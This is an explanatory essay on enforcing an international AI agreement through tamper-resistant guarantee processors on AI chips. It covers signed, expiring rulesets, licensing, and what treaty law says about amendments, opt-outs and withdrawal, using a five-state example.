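# Withdrawal, opt-outs and diverging rules for AI chips governed by an international agreement

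## How a treaty rule reaches a chip

Developers train the most capable AI systems on large clusters of specialized chips, sometimes more than 100,000, and a handful of companies control the design and manufacture of those chips. Several researchers have proposed using the chips themselves to enforce an international agreement on AI. Each chip would come with a security device that stores the agreed rules and blocks computations that break them, and the member states would change the rules by issuing signed updates. No such agreement exists, and no fleet of such chips is publicly known. Anyone drafting such an agreement would have to decide in advance what the chips do when a member state rejects a rule change or leaves. The chips could stop working, fall back to a minimal set of operations, keep the old rules, follow the new ones, or run without limits.

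The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a detailed design for such a system. It is an add-on to an AI chip that checks or enforces rules on the chip's use and that authorized parties can update. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first volume of a three-part report for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

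### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

An inspector visiting a data center cannot tell what its chips have computed. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contrasts this with uranium, whose enrichment level an inspector can measure on site. Computations leave no physical trace, so the flexHEG design places the monitoring next to the chip.

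All instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through a second, much smaller processor, called the guarantee processor. It stores the rules the device currently enforces, called the ruleset, as firmware (the low-level software that runs a piece of hardware). It can block operations and produce an attestation, a cryptographic proof of the device's identity and current ruleset. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that rival governments can search it for back doors.

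A cap on the size of a training run is hard to enforce because thousands of chips share the run, and no single guarantee processor observes the total number of arithmetic operations, the usual measure of size. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the engineering volume of the report, proposes a log to track this total. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations and attaches its log to all the data it sends to other chips. The receiving processor adds any new sources to its own log and, where both logs list the same source, keeps the higher count. Keeping a separate entry for each source prevents double counting when results travel back and forth between two chips. A log of a million sources takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

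A developer could evade the cap by stopping training just below it, exporting the partly trained model, and loading it again as if it were new data. The device could prevent this by delaying unexplained incoming data for months. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a cap of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, a run of 10^27 operations would need ten restarts and take at least 30 months.

The guarantee processor is useless if the owner can remove it, so it shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one immediately erases the device's secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip, for example by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

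The kind of enclosure a treaty needs depends on the adversary. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and those who spend heavily and do not mind discovery. A state that has announced its withdrawal may well belong to the last group, and evidence of tampering will do little to deter it. It is unclear whether any existing enclosure would hold against such a state. When Petrie and Aarne surveyed the market in April 2025, only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, had the top rating under FIPS 140, the certification scheme for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM device. All four would need changes to accommodate the size and heat of an AI chip.

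### Agreements that verify and agreements that enforce

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the report's treaty volume, describes two ways of using the devices. In a verification-based agreement, the devices only provide evidence. States accept common norms, use attestations to show one another that they comply, and retaliate by other means if a state stops complying, most likely by ceasing to comply themselves.

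In a ruleset-based agreement, the chip enforces the rules. It might block training of a model above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks. No government can switch the rules off by itself, because none can authorize a replacement ruleset alone. A state with its own chip industry could still leave gradually by manufacturing chips without guarantee processors, but Aarne and Petrie expect that this would give other states a chance to react.

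Most of the difficulty of leaving an agreement arises with ruleset-based agreements, because the departing state still owns chips that enforce rules it no longer accepts. Leaving a verification-based agreement is technically trivial, because the state stops sending attestations and its chips keep running as before.

Full enforcement on the chip may never be possible. The chip would have to determine from technical data alone whether a computation is dangerous, and that often depends on what somebody later does with the result. Aarne and Petrie consider a mixed approach more promising, in which chips block a few especially risky kinds of training and states share verifiable safety tests for other powerful models.

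### Five states and two versions

In a fictional example, states A, B, C, D and E have concluded a ruleset-based agreement. Each is an approver, a state whose cryptographic signature counts toward authorizing an update. Each state keeps one private key secret, and every device in every country stores the five matching public keys from the day it is assembled. A device uses a public key to check that the holder of the matching private key signed the exact file it received, and nobody can forge that signature without the private key.

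Changing the rules requires four signatures, and extending the current version requires three. Version 1 caps training runs at 10^26 operations, the level above which an earlier US executive order required developers to report to the government. Version 2 lowers the cap to 10^25. Each version has an update lifetime of 90 days, counted here from signing, and then expires unless the states replace or extend it.

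The five governments first vote on the lower cap in whatever body the treaty has created. A to D vote in favor and E votes against. The vote alone does not change any device. Engineers then write the new cap into a firmware file, and A to D each sign the file and publish it with their signatures. Data center operators download the file and load it onto their devices.

Each device now runs a k-of-n signature check, which Petrie and Aarne set out in pseudocode as Algorithm 1. Here the device requires valid signatures from k = 4 of the n = 5 authorized signers. The inputs are the firmware file, the list of signatures with the signers' names, the table of authorized signers with their public keys, and the number k. The device first computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit. It then goes through the signatures one by one, skipping any signer who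 is not in the table or whom it has already counted, and tests each remaining signature against the hash and the signer's public key. It accepts the update as soon as it has k valid signatures and rejects it if the list runs out first.

The algorithm counts only approvals, so E's vote against version 2 has no effect on the devices beyond a missing signature. Four signatures are enough, so devices in E's own data centers will accept version 2 just as devices elsewhere will. E's government can forbid its operators to install the file, but it cannot make the chips reject it or write a version of its own that they would accept.

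Algorithm 1 also does not check version numbers. Version 1 still carries valid signatures, so an operator could reinstall it after trying version 2. Rollback protection prevents this by keeping a version number in the device's secure memory. The device will not install anything numbered lower than what it has already run, so an operator who has moved to version 2 cannot return to version 1.

In practice, signing rules could be more varied. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a single number within an agreed range. A treaty written that way might treat the move from 10^26 to 10^25 as a minor adjustment. An update can also change who signs or how many signatures are required, which matters once a state that holds a key has left.

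### Making old rules run out

Under a verification-based agreement, operators can install updates when they like. An attestation identifies the ruleset behind it, so other governments can tell when a data center is still on version 1 and respond as they see fit. Voluntary updates do not work for enforcement, because an operator who dislikes the lower cap can choose not to install version 2. Rollback protection also gives states a reason to delay. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could wait until its rivals have installed the stricter version, which they cannot undo, and then be the only one still able to break the new rules.

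Petrie and Aarne's remedy is a signed, time-limited license. A device without a valid license stops or restricts itself. Each license states a minimum version number. The guarantee processor blocks the chip if the chip has run for too long without a new license, or if the minimum in the license is higher than the version installed. Once new licenses set the minimum at version 2, an operator on version 1 has to update or stop. The operator can delay this by not loading the new license, but only until the old one expires.

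The method works without an internet connection. A license is a small signed file that the device checks against a public key already in its memory, so a courier could carry it into an isolated data center on a memory stick. For frequent renewals, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which are one-way links that would let licenses in and nothing out. O'Gara and colleagues describe two safeguards against reuse. Each license works only on the device it names, and its serial number lets the device refuse licenses older than the last one it used. Intel already sells licenses of this general kind, which unlock functions on some of its chips.

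A three-month license lets an operator ignore a new rule for up to three months, but renewing licenses every day would be a burden. The device also needs a trustworthy way to measure time. It could count processor cycles, but an operator could then leave chips idle and save up permitted use for later.

Aarne and Petrie reach a similar result by giving each update a lifetime, which an onboard clock tracks. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the idea, called for firmware signed by several parties and renewed by periodic broadcasts, and for a clock protected by the tamper sensors. Aarne and Petrie suggest a typical lifetime of about three months, and perhaps one month for the first versions so that bug fixes spread quickly. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, they can sign a lifetime extension, a message that keeps the current ruleset valid for longer.

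The five states rely on each version of the rules expiring after a set time. Suppose they all signed version 1 on day 0, and A to D signed version 2 on day 60. E's data centers can stay on version 1 until it expires on day 90, so for 30 days they may carry out training runs ten times larger than those allowed at data centers that have updated. E cannot extend version 1 by itself, because an extension takes three signatures. Whether its chips lock or fall back to a minimal ruleset after day 90 depends on a separate design decision.

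The threshold for extensions matters because a low one could give a state an opt-out that nobody had granted it. In the simplest arrangement that Aarne and Petrie consider, one approver's signature is enough to extend the current version, so E could renew version 1 every 90 days for as long as it liked. Aarne and Petrie also worry about approvers who sign a new version publicly and an extension of the old one in secret, because a device running on the extension cannot detect that a newer version exists. With thresholds of four and three among five states, version 2 and an extended version 1 can both be valid only if at least two states sign both.

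### Deadlock, rejection and withdrawal

Three different events can interrupt the flow of updates, and they call for different responses.

A deadlock occurs when the approvers cannot collect enough signatures for any new version. If D had joined E in refusing, version 2 would have had three signatures and failed. Three states could still have extended version 1, which would have kept all five under the same rules. If only two had been willing to extend it, the rules would have expired for all five on the same day.

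E rejects an adopted amendment when it votes against version 2, but the amendment gets its four signatures and takes effect anyway. E does not want the amendment to apply at home. If E stays in the agreement without being bound by the amendment, it has an opt-out. The signing process has no such status. Unless the designers add one, E's chips, like all the others, will expire if they don't accept version 2.

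If E withdraws from the agreement, no version binds it any longer, but its chips still hold the five public keys and need new signatures every 90 days. E's own key stays on the list in every device abroad until an update removes it.

The signing rule determines whether a member can reject an adopted amendment. In the basic configuration that Aarne and Petrie recommend, every approver must sign every new version. If any of them refuses, the result is deadlock, and no amendment is adopted for anyone to opt out of. Only a member without a key could be outvoted. Aarne and Petrie have in mind a small set of major states or blocs as approvers, with smaller states perhaps sharing a key.

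With k-of-n signing, a state can block a change alone only if it controls more than n − k votes. (Aarne and Petrie give the figure as n − k, which is one vote too few.) In the example, n − k is one, so E cannot block version 2 with its single vote, but D and E together could. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes for a veto, because the others could otherwise combine to pass rules against them, such as ones that slow down a type of chip used mainly in one country. If Aarne and Petrie are right, a treaty among great powers would see deadlocks and withdrawals more often than opt-outs. Vetoes would also keep the rules from being stricter than the most risk-tolerant state with a veto will accept.

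### Hardware and diplomacy at the end of 2026

Parts of the flexHEG design exist, but there is no public sign of a complete device fit for treaty use. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned one prototype, which takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use. They wanted deployment at scale by 2027, but they estimated that adding the hardware to all leading new chip designs would take one to four years, and that those chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers began now, that process would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Retrofitting existing chips would be quicker, but the added parts would be easier to detach. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also expects older chips to run for years with limited guarantees or none.

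Research in 2026 has been largely theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey, recommends enclosed guarantee processors for high-assurance international verification but warns that each one is a single point of failure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design meant to avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. The paper calls the design "conceptual for now", though the components are already available. The company OPAQUE has published an open standard that ties a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, to approved hardware. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and no real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

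The chip monitoring closest to real use supports export controls. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool covers about 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), but Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start. The same article cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that such tools can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses location checks as a way to help regulators catch smuggling. A device that enforces a jointly signed ruleset would have to do much more, and this requirement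 comes from a single company.

Diplomacy has moved less. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 25, 2026 and agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The meeting produced no binding agreement. Its concrete result, according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, was a continuing dialogue and a plan to discuss how the two countries might notify each other of AI incidents.

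The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, with their disputes over AI chips and export controls still open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. The reported results of the two meetings include no cap on training runs and no shared control over chips.

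## What treaty law says about rejecting an amendment or leaving

The five states in the example can write almost any rule on rejection and withdrawal into their treaty. If they leave something out, the default rules in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) apply. More than 110 states have joined the Convention, including China. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it treats many of the provisions as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined.

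### Two versions of one treaty

Article 40 covers amendments to treaties with many parties. Under paragraph 4, an amendment "does not bind any State already a party" that has not accepted it. If A to D accept the lower cap and E does not, the new cap of 10^25 operations applies among A to D, while the original cap of 10^26 still applies between E and each of the others. Under paragraph 5, a sixth state that joins later becomes a party to the amended treaty, and to the original one in its dealings with E, unless it declares otherwise.

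This works well when states owe duties to each other in pairs. Under an extradition treaty, A could hand suspects to B under the new rules and to E under the old ones. A training cap is harder to divide this way. If a developer in A plans a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, A owes it to B, C and D to stop the run. Its looser duty to E makes no difference, so A has to follow the stricter cap everywhere. E may carry out runs ten times larger and still benefits from the others' restraint.

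Article 40 applies only if the treaty does not provide otherwise, so drafters can remove this opt-out by letting parties set new caps without an amendment. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a qualified majority of parties can tighten the schedule for phasing out a listed chemical, and the change binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

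Draft AI treaties tend to use the first of these procedures but leave details open. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) sets an initial cap of 10^24 operations, has the parties review it at least once a year, and makes a future agency responsible for adjusting it. The draft has no article on amendments. A state that opposed a lower cap could argue that the change is an amendment and needs its consent, and the other parties could reply that the state had already accepted the agency's power to adjust the cap.

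*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes training thresholds that can change after the agreement takes effect. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, because an agreement is easier to modify when fewer parties have to agree. A state outside the council would probably have little say over a lower threshold.

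### When a state may leave

Article 54 allows a state to withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. E could try to negotiate its departure, but any of the other four could refuse.

If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 bars E from leaving unless E can establish that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, E would have to give twelve months' notice. When North Korea announced in 1997 that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also has no withdrawal clause, the UN Secretary-General replied that it could not do so without the consent of all the other parties.

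It is hard to predict whether E could leave an AI treaty that has no withdrawal clause. E could argue that no government would permanently hand over control of its computing infrastructure. The others could point out that arms control treaties nearly always include a withdrawal clause, so omitting one looks deliberate.

Article 62 also allows a party to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Finke (2026) suggests in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the article might apply if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

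That example would have trouble meeting the requirement that nobody foresaw the change, because researchers already discuss the danger of outsiders catching up and the negotiators would surely discuss it too. The International Court of Justice has also read the article narrowly. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to end a treaty on building dams on the Danube. Hungary had cited political upheaval, falling economic returns and new environmental knowledge, but the court did not consider the new knowledge completely unforeseen. E would be unlikely to do better by arguing that AI had advanced faster than it expected.

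### Breach and the duties that survive an exit

Article 60 applies if E stays in the treaty and breaks a rule that binds it. The breach must be material, meaning that E either repudiates the treaty without a legal basis or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A secret training run above the cap would almost certainly qualify. An order forbidding E's operators to install version 2 might also qualify, if version 2 binds E. But if the treaty allows E to reject the lower cap, doing so is not a breach, and the other parties gain no right to respond under this article.

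If E commits a material breach, A to D can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either toward E alone or among all five. A state that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and E. Any one of the four can suspend its own obligations toward every party if the treaty is one where a breach "radically changes the position of every party". The drafters of this provision had disarmament treaties in mind, and a cap on training runs is similar. A could therefore lawfully exceed 10^25 operations because E had done so.

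Once a withdrawal takes effect, Article 70 releases the departing state from "any obligation further to perform the treaty", but it doesn't affect rights, obligations or legal situations that arose earlier. E would still owe unpaid contributions and compensation for any breach it committed as a member, and a model it had lawfully trained would stay lawful. A continuing duty, such as leaving guarantee processors in place, would presumably end with E's membership. Article 70 applies unless the treaty provides otherwise, so drafters who want that duty to outlast membership have to write that into the treaty.

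### The split in the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations, which govern how states prepare for and report disease outbreaks, are the best current example of several versions of an agreement being in force at once. An amendment binds every state that does not reject it by a deadline. If a state rejects it in time, the amendment "shall not enter into force with respect to that State", which remains a party under the older text.

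The World Health Assembly adopted a broad set of amendments on June 1, 2024. The World Health Organization (WHO) notified governments on September 19. Most governments had ten months from then to object, and the amendments took effect a year after the notification. Eleven states rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States.

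Most of the eleven did not oppose the content. Seven said they had not completed their domestic approval procedures, and Canada described its rejection as a way to gain time. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political objections. In 2022 the assembly had cut the period for objections from 18 months to ten, which made it harder to finish domestic approval in time. A chip ruleset that expires after 90 days would give parliaments far less time.

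Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the 2022 change as well, so the older, longer deadlines still applied to them. WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, a presentation from after December 2025, counts three versions of the regulations in force among 197 parties. The fully amended version applied to 184 states. Nine used the version without the 2024 amendments, and the four that had rejected the 2022 change used one last amended in 2014. Germany was no longer among the nine, which implies that it had withdrawn its rejection, as the regulations allow at any time.

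For those four states, the 2024 amendments were due to take effect on September 19, 2026, unless they objected by March of that year. The Netherlands had already objected. Any of the others that accepted the 2024 amendments but still rejected the 2022 ones would be bound by a fourth version of the text, with the new health rules and the old deadlines. Each amendment that states can reject separately can double the number of possible versions.

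Some governments sought exceptions or more time instead of rejecting the 2024 amendments outright. Switzerland accepted them with a reservation about managing misinformation, and the Holy See made reservations about financing and the settlement of disputes. France, South Africa and six others asked for up to another year to adjust their laws and administration. E might likewise accept the lower cap but ask to exempt one kind of model or to start later.

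The split has created some uncertainty. The amendments added a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which does not exist in the versions that apply to the rejecting states. They also created a committee open to all parties, but do not specify whether a state that has rejected the committee can sit on it. Still, nothing stops working in a country that rejects an amendment, because its health officials can carry on under the old text.

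### Treaties that make dissenters accept or leave

Members of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, could not reject an amendment to its founding treaty and remain members. Under Article 26 of the League Covenant (1919), an amendment did not bind a member that declared its dissent, but "in that case it shall cease to be a Member of the League". Every state on the League's Council and a majority of the Assembly had to ratify an amendment before it took effect. Council members, including the great powers, could therefore block an amendment, so only members outside the Council risked losing their membership by rejecting one.

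Several amendments took effect in the 1920s, but no member is known to have left under Article 26. Japan, Germany and Italy all used the ordinary withdrawal clause. The League's record therefore offers little evidence of how governments behave when they must accept a new rule or give up their membership.

Under the Rome Statute (1998), the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, most amendments bind all parties, including those that have not accepted them, a year after seven-eighths of the parties have ratified. Under Article 121(6), a state that has not accepted such an amendment "may withdraw from this Statute with immediate effect" if it gives notice within a year of the amendment's entry into force. Ordinary withdrawal takes effect only after a waiting period. Either way, the state remains bound by duties that arose while it was a party.

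Amendments to the list and definitions of crimes, by contrast, apply only to states that accept them. An AI treaty could make a similar distinction by letting states opt out of new kinds of restriction but not out of changes to a number in an existing one.

No state has used the immediate exit. Burundi and the Philippines left the court under the ordinary withdrawal clause. One amendment that needs the seven-eighths majority was adopted in 2015 and was still far short of it ten years later. In a treaty with only five members, seven-eighths rounds up to all five, so E's refusal would block the lower cap and E would not need to leave. The Rome rule could only work in the example with a lower threshold, such as four states out of five.

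An amendment to the UN Charter (1945) binds all members, even those that reject it, once two-thirds of them have ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, but delegates at the San Francisco conference that drafted it adopted a separate declaration on withdrawal. They declared that it was not the organization's purpose to compel a member to stay if its rights and obligations were "changed by Charter amendment in which it has not concurred" and which it could not accept.

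Members have since enlarged the Security Council once and the Economic and Social Council twice, and none left over the changes. France and the Soviet Union voted against enlarging the Security Council in 1963 but later ratified the amendment. Indonesia, the only member to announce a withdrawal, did so in 1965 to protest Malaysia's seat on the Security Council. It returned the following year, and the UN treated its absence as a pause in cooperation. These amendments changed the size of two bodies and imposed no new limits on what members could do at home, so a lower cap on AI training could well meet more resistance.

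### The extraordinary-events clause

Arms control treaties usually have their own withdrawal clause, and much of its wording has stayed the same since the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968), a state may withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must notify the other parties and the UN Security Council in advance and describe the events.

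The words "if it decides" leave the judgment to the departing state. That state must give a reason, but the clause does not require anyone else to accept the reason. In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under a similar clause, citing efforts by other states and by terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. President Putin called the decision a mistake but acknowledged that the treaty allowed it.

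Miotti copies the clause almost word for word into the draft AI treaty, with six months' notice. The departing state must notify the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's records, but need not inform the Security Council. Finke also recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. Under such a clause, E could cite the lower cap as the extraordinary event. The other parties might be unconvinced, since E joined a treaty whose cap was meant to change, but the text gives them no power to overrule E.

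A self-judging clause does not prevent disputes. Finke points out that the UN does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. Finke leaves open how the members of an AI treaty should handle a contested exit.

### Legal status and what the chip enforces

The requirements for the chips in E's data centers would differ under each way of handling dissent. The table assumes that the treaty has no separate hardware rules and that the lower cap has been adopted over E's objection.

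| Treaty rule | E's legal position | What E's chips would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| An amendment binds only states that accept it (International Health Regulations) | Member with a cap of 10^26 | Keep enforcing version 1 for as long as E rejects version 2 |
| Dissent ends membership (League Covenant) | Outside the treaty, with no cap | Stop enforcing treaty rules when membership ends |
| Dissent opens an immediate exit (Rome Statute) | Cap of 10^25 until E gives notice, then none | Enforce version 2, then drop it on the day of the notice |
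| Dissenters are bound but may leave (UN Charter and San Francisco declaration) | Cap of 10^25 for as long as E remains a member | Enforce version 2 until E leaves |

The expiry of version 1 pushes E's operators toward version 2, but the devices have no built-in way to make them switch. To keep version 1 running lawfully, E needs at least two states that have adopted the stricter cap to sign each extension. E could argue that the original treaty is still in force between it and those states, and that they must perform it in good faith, which includes signing. The treaty could make signing an explicit duty, but version 1 would still expire on E's chips if those states refused to sign.

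Under the League rule, E might be free of the treaty on day 60, when the others adopt version 2. Its chips would keep enforcing the cap of 10^26 until day 90 and then expire. Releasing them properly would take a new file with four signatures, so E would need help from three of the remaining members. The Rome rule creates the same problem. The San Francisco declaration adds another, because it sets no exit procedure or date that a signed update could refer to.

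A state can also be legally bound by a rule that its chips do not yet enforce. If version 2 takes legal effect for all five states on day 60, the lower cap binds E immediately, although its chips can stay on version 1 until day 90. The law would also cover any older chips in E that have no guarantee processor and enforce nothing.

A notice period can produce either mismatch. Suppose E gives six months' notice, as in Miotti's draft, on the day its chips start a new 90-day version of the rules. Those rules expire about halfway through the notice period, while E is still a member. If the other members refuse to renew them and the chips stop, E loses the use of hardware the treaty still entitles it to operate. If the chips instead run without limits, the cap still binds E but nothing on the chips enforces it.

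States that stay in the treaty face a similar problem after a breach. Article 60 may allow A to suspend its own obligations because E has cheated, but A's chips will still enforce the lower cap. A would need three other signatures to change that, so in practice each state would need the consent of others to use a right it holds individually.

A disputed withdrawal is harder still, because governments can disagree for years about whether a state has validly left a treaty, and international law can leave the question open. But a chip whose rules are about to expire needs a valid signature by a fixed date, and the states on the other side of the dispute hold most of the signing keys.

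## What a chip does when its rules expire

On day 90, version 1 expires on every chip in E's data centers. E voted against version 2, and its operators have not installed it. Lawyers may still be arguing over whether E is a dissenting member or has left the treaty, but the answer doesn't affect the chips, because each one works from five public keys, a clock and the expired ruleset.

Five outcomes are possible. The chips can lock and stop working until someone loads a valid file. They can revert to a baseline ruleset, a minimal and permanent set of allowed operations. They can stay on version 1 if enough states have signed a lifetime extension. They can move to version 2 despite E's objection. Or they can unlock and keep working with no treaty rules.

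A chip can lock, revert or unlock without a signature. Its designers build in one of these responses, and the guarantee processor carries it out when the rules expire. But an extension or a new version is a file that someone has to sign and load in time. Much of E's position on day 90 therefore depends on what engineers and negotiators decided, years earlier, that a chip should do when no file arrives.

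### Why the permission has to lapse

The alternative, letting chips run until the other states send a signed order to stop, would not work against an unwilling owner. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what information reaches the device and can block any stop signal, so E's operators would not load the order. Petrie (2025) also notes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that a signal cannot reliably reach chips that are offline, shielded and in an unknown place. If a chip needs fresh permission to continue, blocking messages does not keep it running, because it stops when its current permission expires. CNAS (2024), a think tank in Washington, sketched a security module on this principle, which would block a chip unless its firmware and any required license were up to date.

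The 2025 design by Petrie spreads the same mechanism across thousands of small circuits on each chip. Each circuit stores a usage allowance that starts at zero whenever the power comes on. To replenish it, the circuit generates a random number, the owner passes that number to the licensing authority, and the authority returns a license valid only for that number. Each permitted operation then lowers the allowance by one. When the allowance is zero, the circuit blocks logic that the chip needs to work. A power cut would therefore end E's computing if nobody would issue it new licenses, whereas a 90-day ruleset tracked by a protected clock would survive a restart.

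A chip stops when its license expires, whether the renewal was deliberately refused or a network failure kept it from arriving. Petrie therefore suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would be permanently unusable, so the design calls for encrypted backups in several countries or regions.

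Owners can also hoard permissions. Petrie (2024) describes an earlier design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* and gives the example of a license for 10^15 clock cycles, which is about a week of continuous use at 1.7 billion cycles a second. An owner who expected a dispute could save up licenses, so Petrie suggests that before issuing more, regulators ask for proof that the owner has used the old ones. The five states would face the same problem if they signed extensions far in advance. If E already held a year's worth of extensions for version 1, it could ignore version 2 for a year.

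### Choosing the update lifetime

Each update specifies its own lifetime, so the approvers can change the lifetime from one update to the next. Aarne and Petrie expect that states might shorten it if AI began to change so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

A shorter lifetime leaves less time to exploit an outdated rule. If the states adopted version 2 the day after version 1 took effect, E could keep the looser cap for 89 more days with a three-month lifetime but only 29 with a one-month lifetime. But with a one-month lifetime, every data center in the agreement would always be within a month of expiry. A government in a dispute would have at most a month to find a solution before its chips stopped or lost most of their uses.

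The hardware may also limit how many times a license can be renewed. A device can prevent reuse by keeping a permanent record of the licenses or extensions it has accepted. Petrie's 2024 design could do this by blowing a tiny fuse for each license, but existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. Quarterly renewal would use 20 fuses in five years, while daily renewal would use more than 1,800. A chip designed for the purpose could have enough for either. For chips that cannot keep a secure record, Petrie suggests that the chip send the authority a new request containing random data each time and accept only a license that answers that request.

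### Locking

If E's chips lock, their owners cannot use them for anything. Training stops, and so do scientific simulations and services that run finished models. The guarantee processor keeps working so that it can check new files.

To restart the chips on version 1, E needs three signatures on an extension. It can provide one itself, so any three of the other four states can block the extension by refusing to sign. But version 2 is a published file with four valid signatures, and E's chips will accept it. Because of the lock, E must either accept the lower cap or do no AI computing.

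The same would be true after E withdrew. As long as A to D publish updates that work on any device, E can load them and keep its chips running under the members' rules. To shut E's chips down completely, the other states would need licenses that name individual devices. Petrie and colleagues distinguish the two mechanisms because a ruleset is generally the same for everyone and hard to aim at one country, while an authority that issues licenses device by device can cut off anyone it chooses.

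A deadlock would be much worse. If the states agreed on neither a new version nor an extension, AI chips in all five countries would stop on day 90. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility would make the system unstable, because an approver could demand concessions in return for its signature.

They also consider the opposite view, that such a veto might be desirable. If frontier AI could endanger everyone, it may be reasonable to continue work on it only while every major power consents. They think this is most practical if some chips do research and development and others only serve users. A veto would then halt the research, while the chips serving users would keep running under a baseline ruleset.

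### The baseline ruleset

With a baseline ruleset, E's chips would keep working after day 90 but could do much less. Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of use this ruleset could allow.

One baseline allows any computation on a small, isolated cluster. The guarantee processors would have to confirm how many chips are connected and how much data can leave the group. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways of limiting clusters. A manufacturer can bind a fixed set of chips into a pod, with fast links inside and very slow ones to the outside, or the devices can enforce an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on their total bandwidth. This baseline needs the adjustable cap, because E's chips have to work in large clusters while their ruleset is valid.

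The treaty would also have to define a small cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in several draft agreements. The strictest draft, by Scher and colleagues, would require monitoring of any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so 16 of them would need about 20 years to reach the version 2 cap of 10^25 operations, and 100 would need a little over three years.

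One argument for the larger figure is that inspectors would struggle to find 100 H100s, which, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, fit into a 12-meter container without any distinctive cooling equipment. Petrie and colleagues argue that it is largely futile to restrict amounts of computing that bad actors can obtain elsewhere. But in about four months, 100 H100s could perform 10^24 operations, the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training.

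Whatever the cluster size, most of the safety comes from isolating the clusters from one another. If E owned 100,000 chips, it could form 6,250 clusters of 16, and just 100 of those clusters working together could reach 10^25 operations in about ten weeks. The limit on outgoing data therefore has to be tight. One proposal from a US government consultation on export controls would keep traffic outside an approved group of chips below one gigabyte a second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such on-chip limits as speculative. It also reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but the methods are improving.

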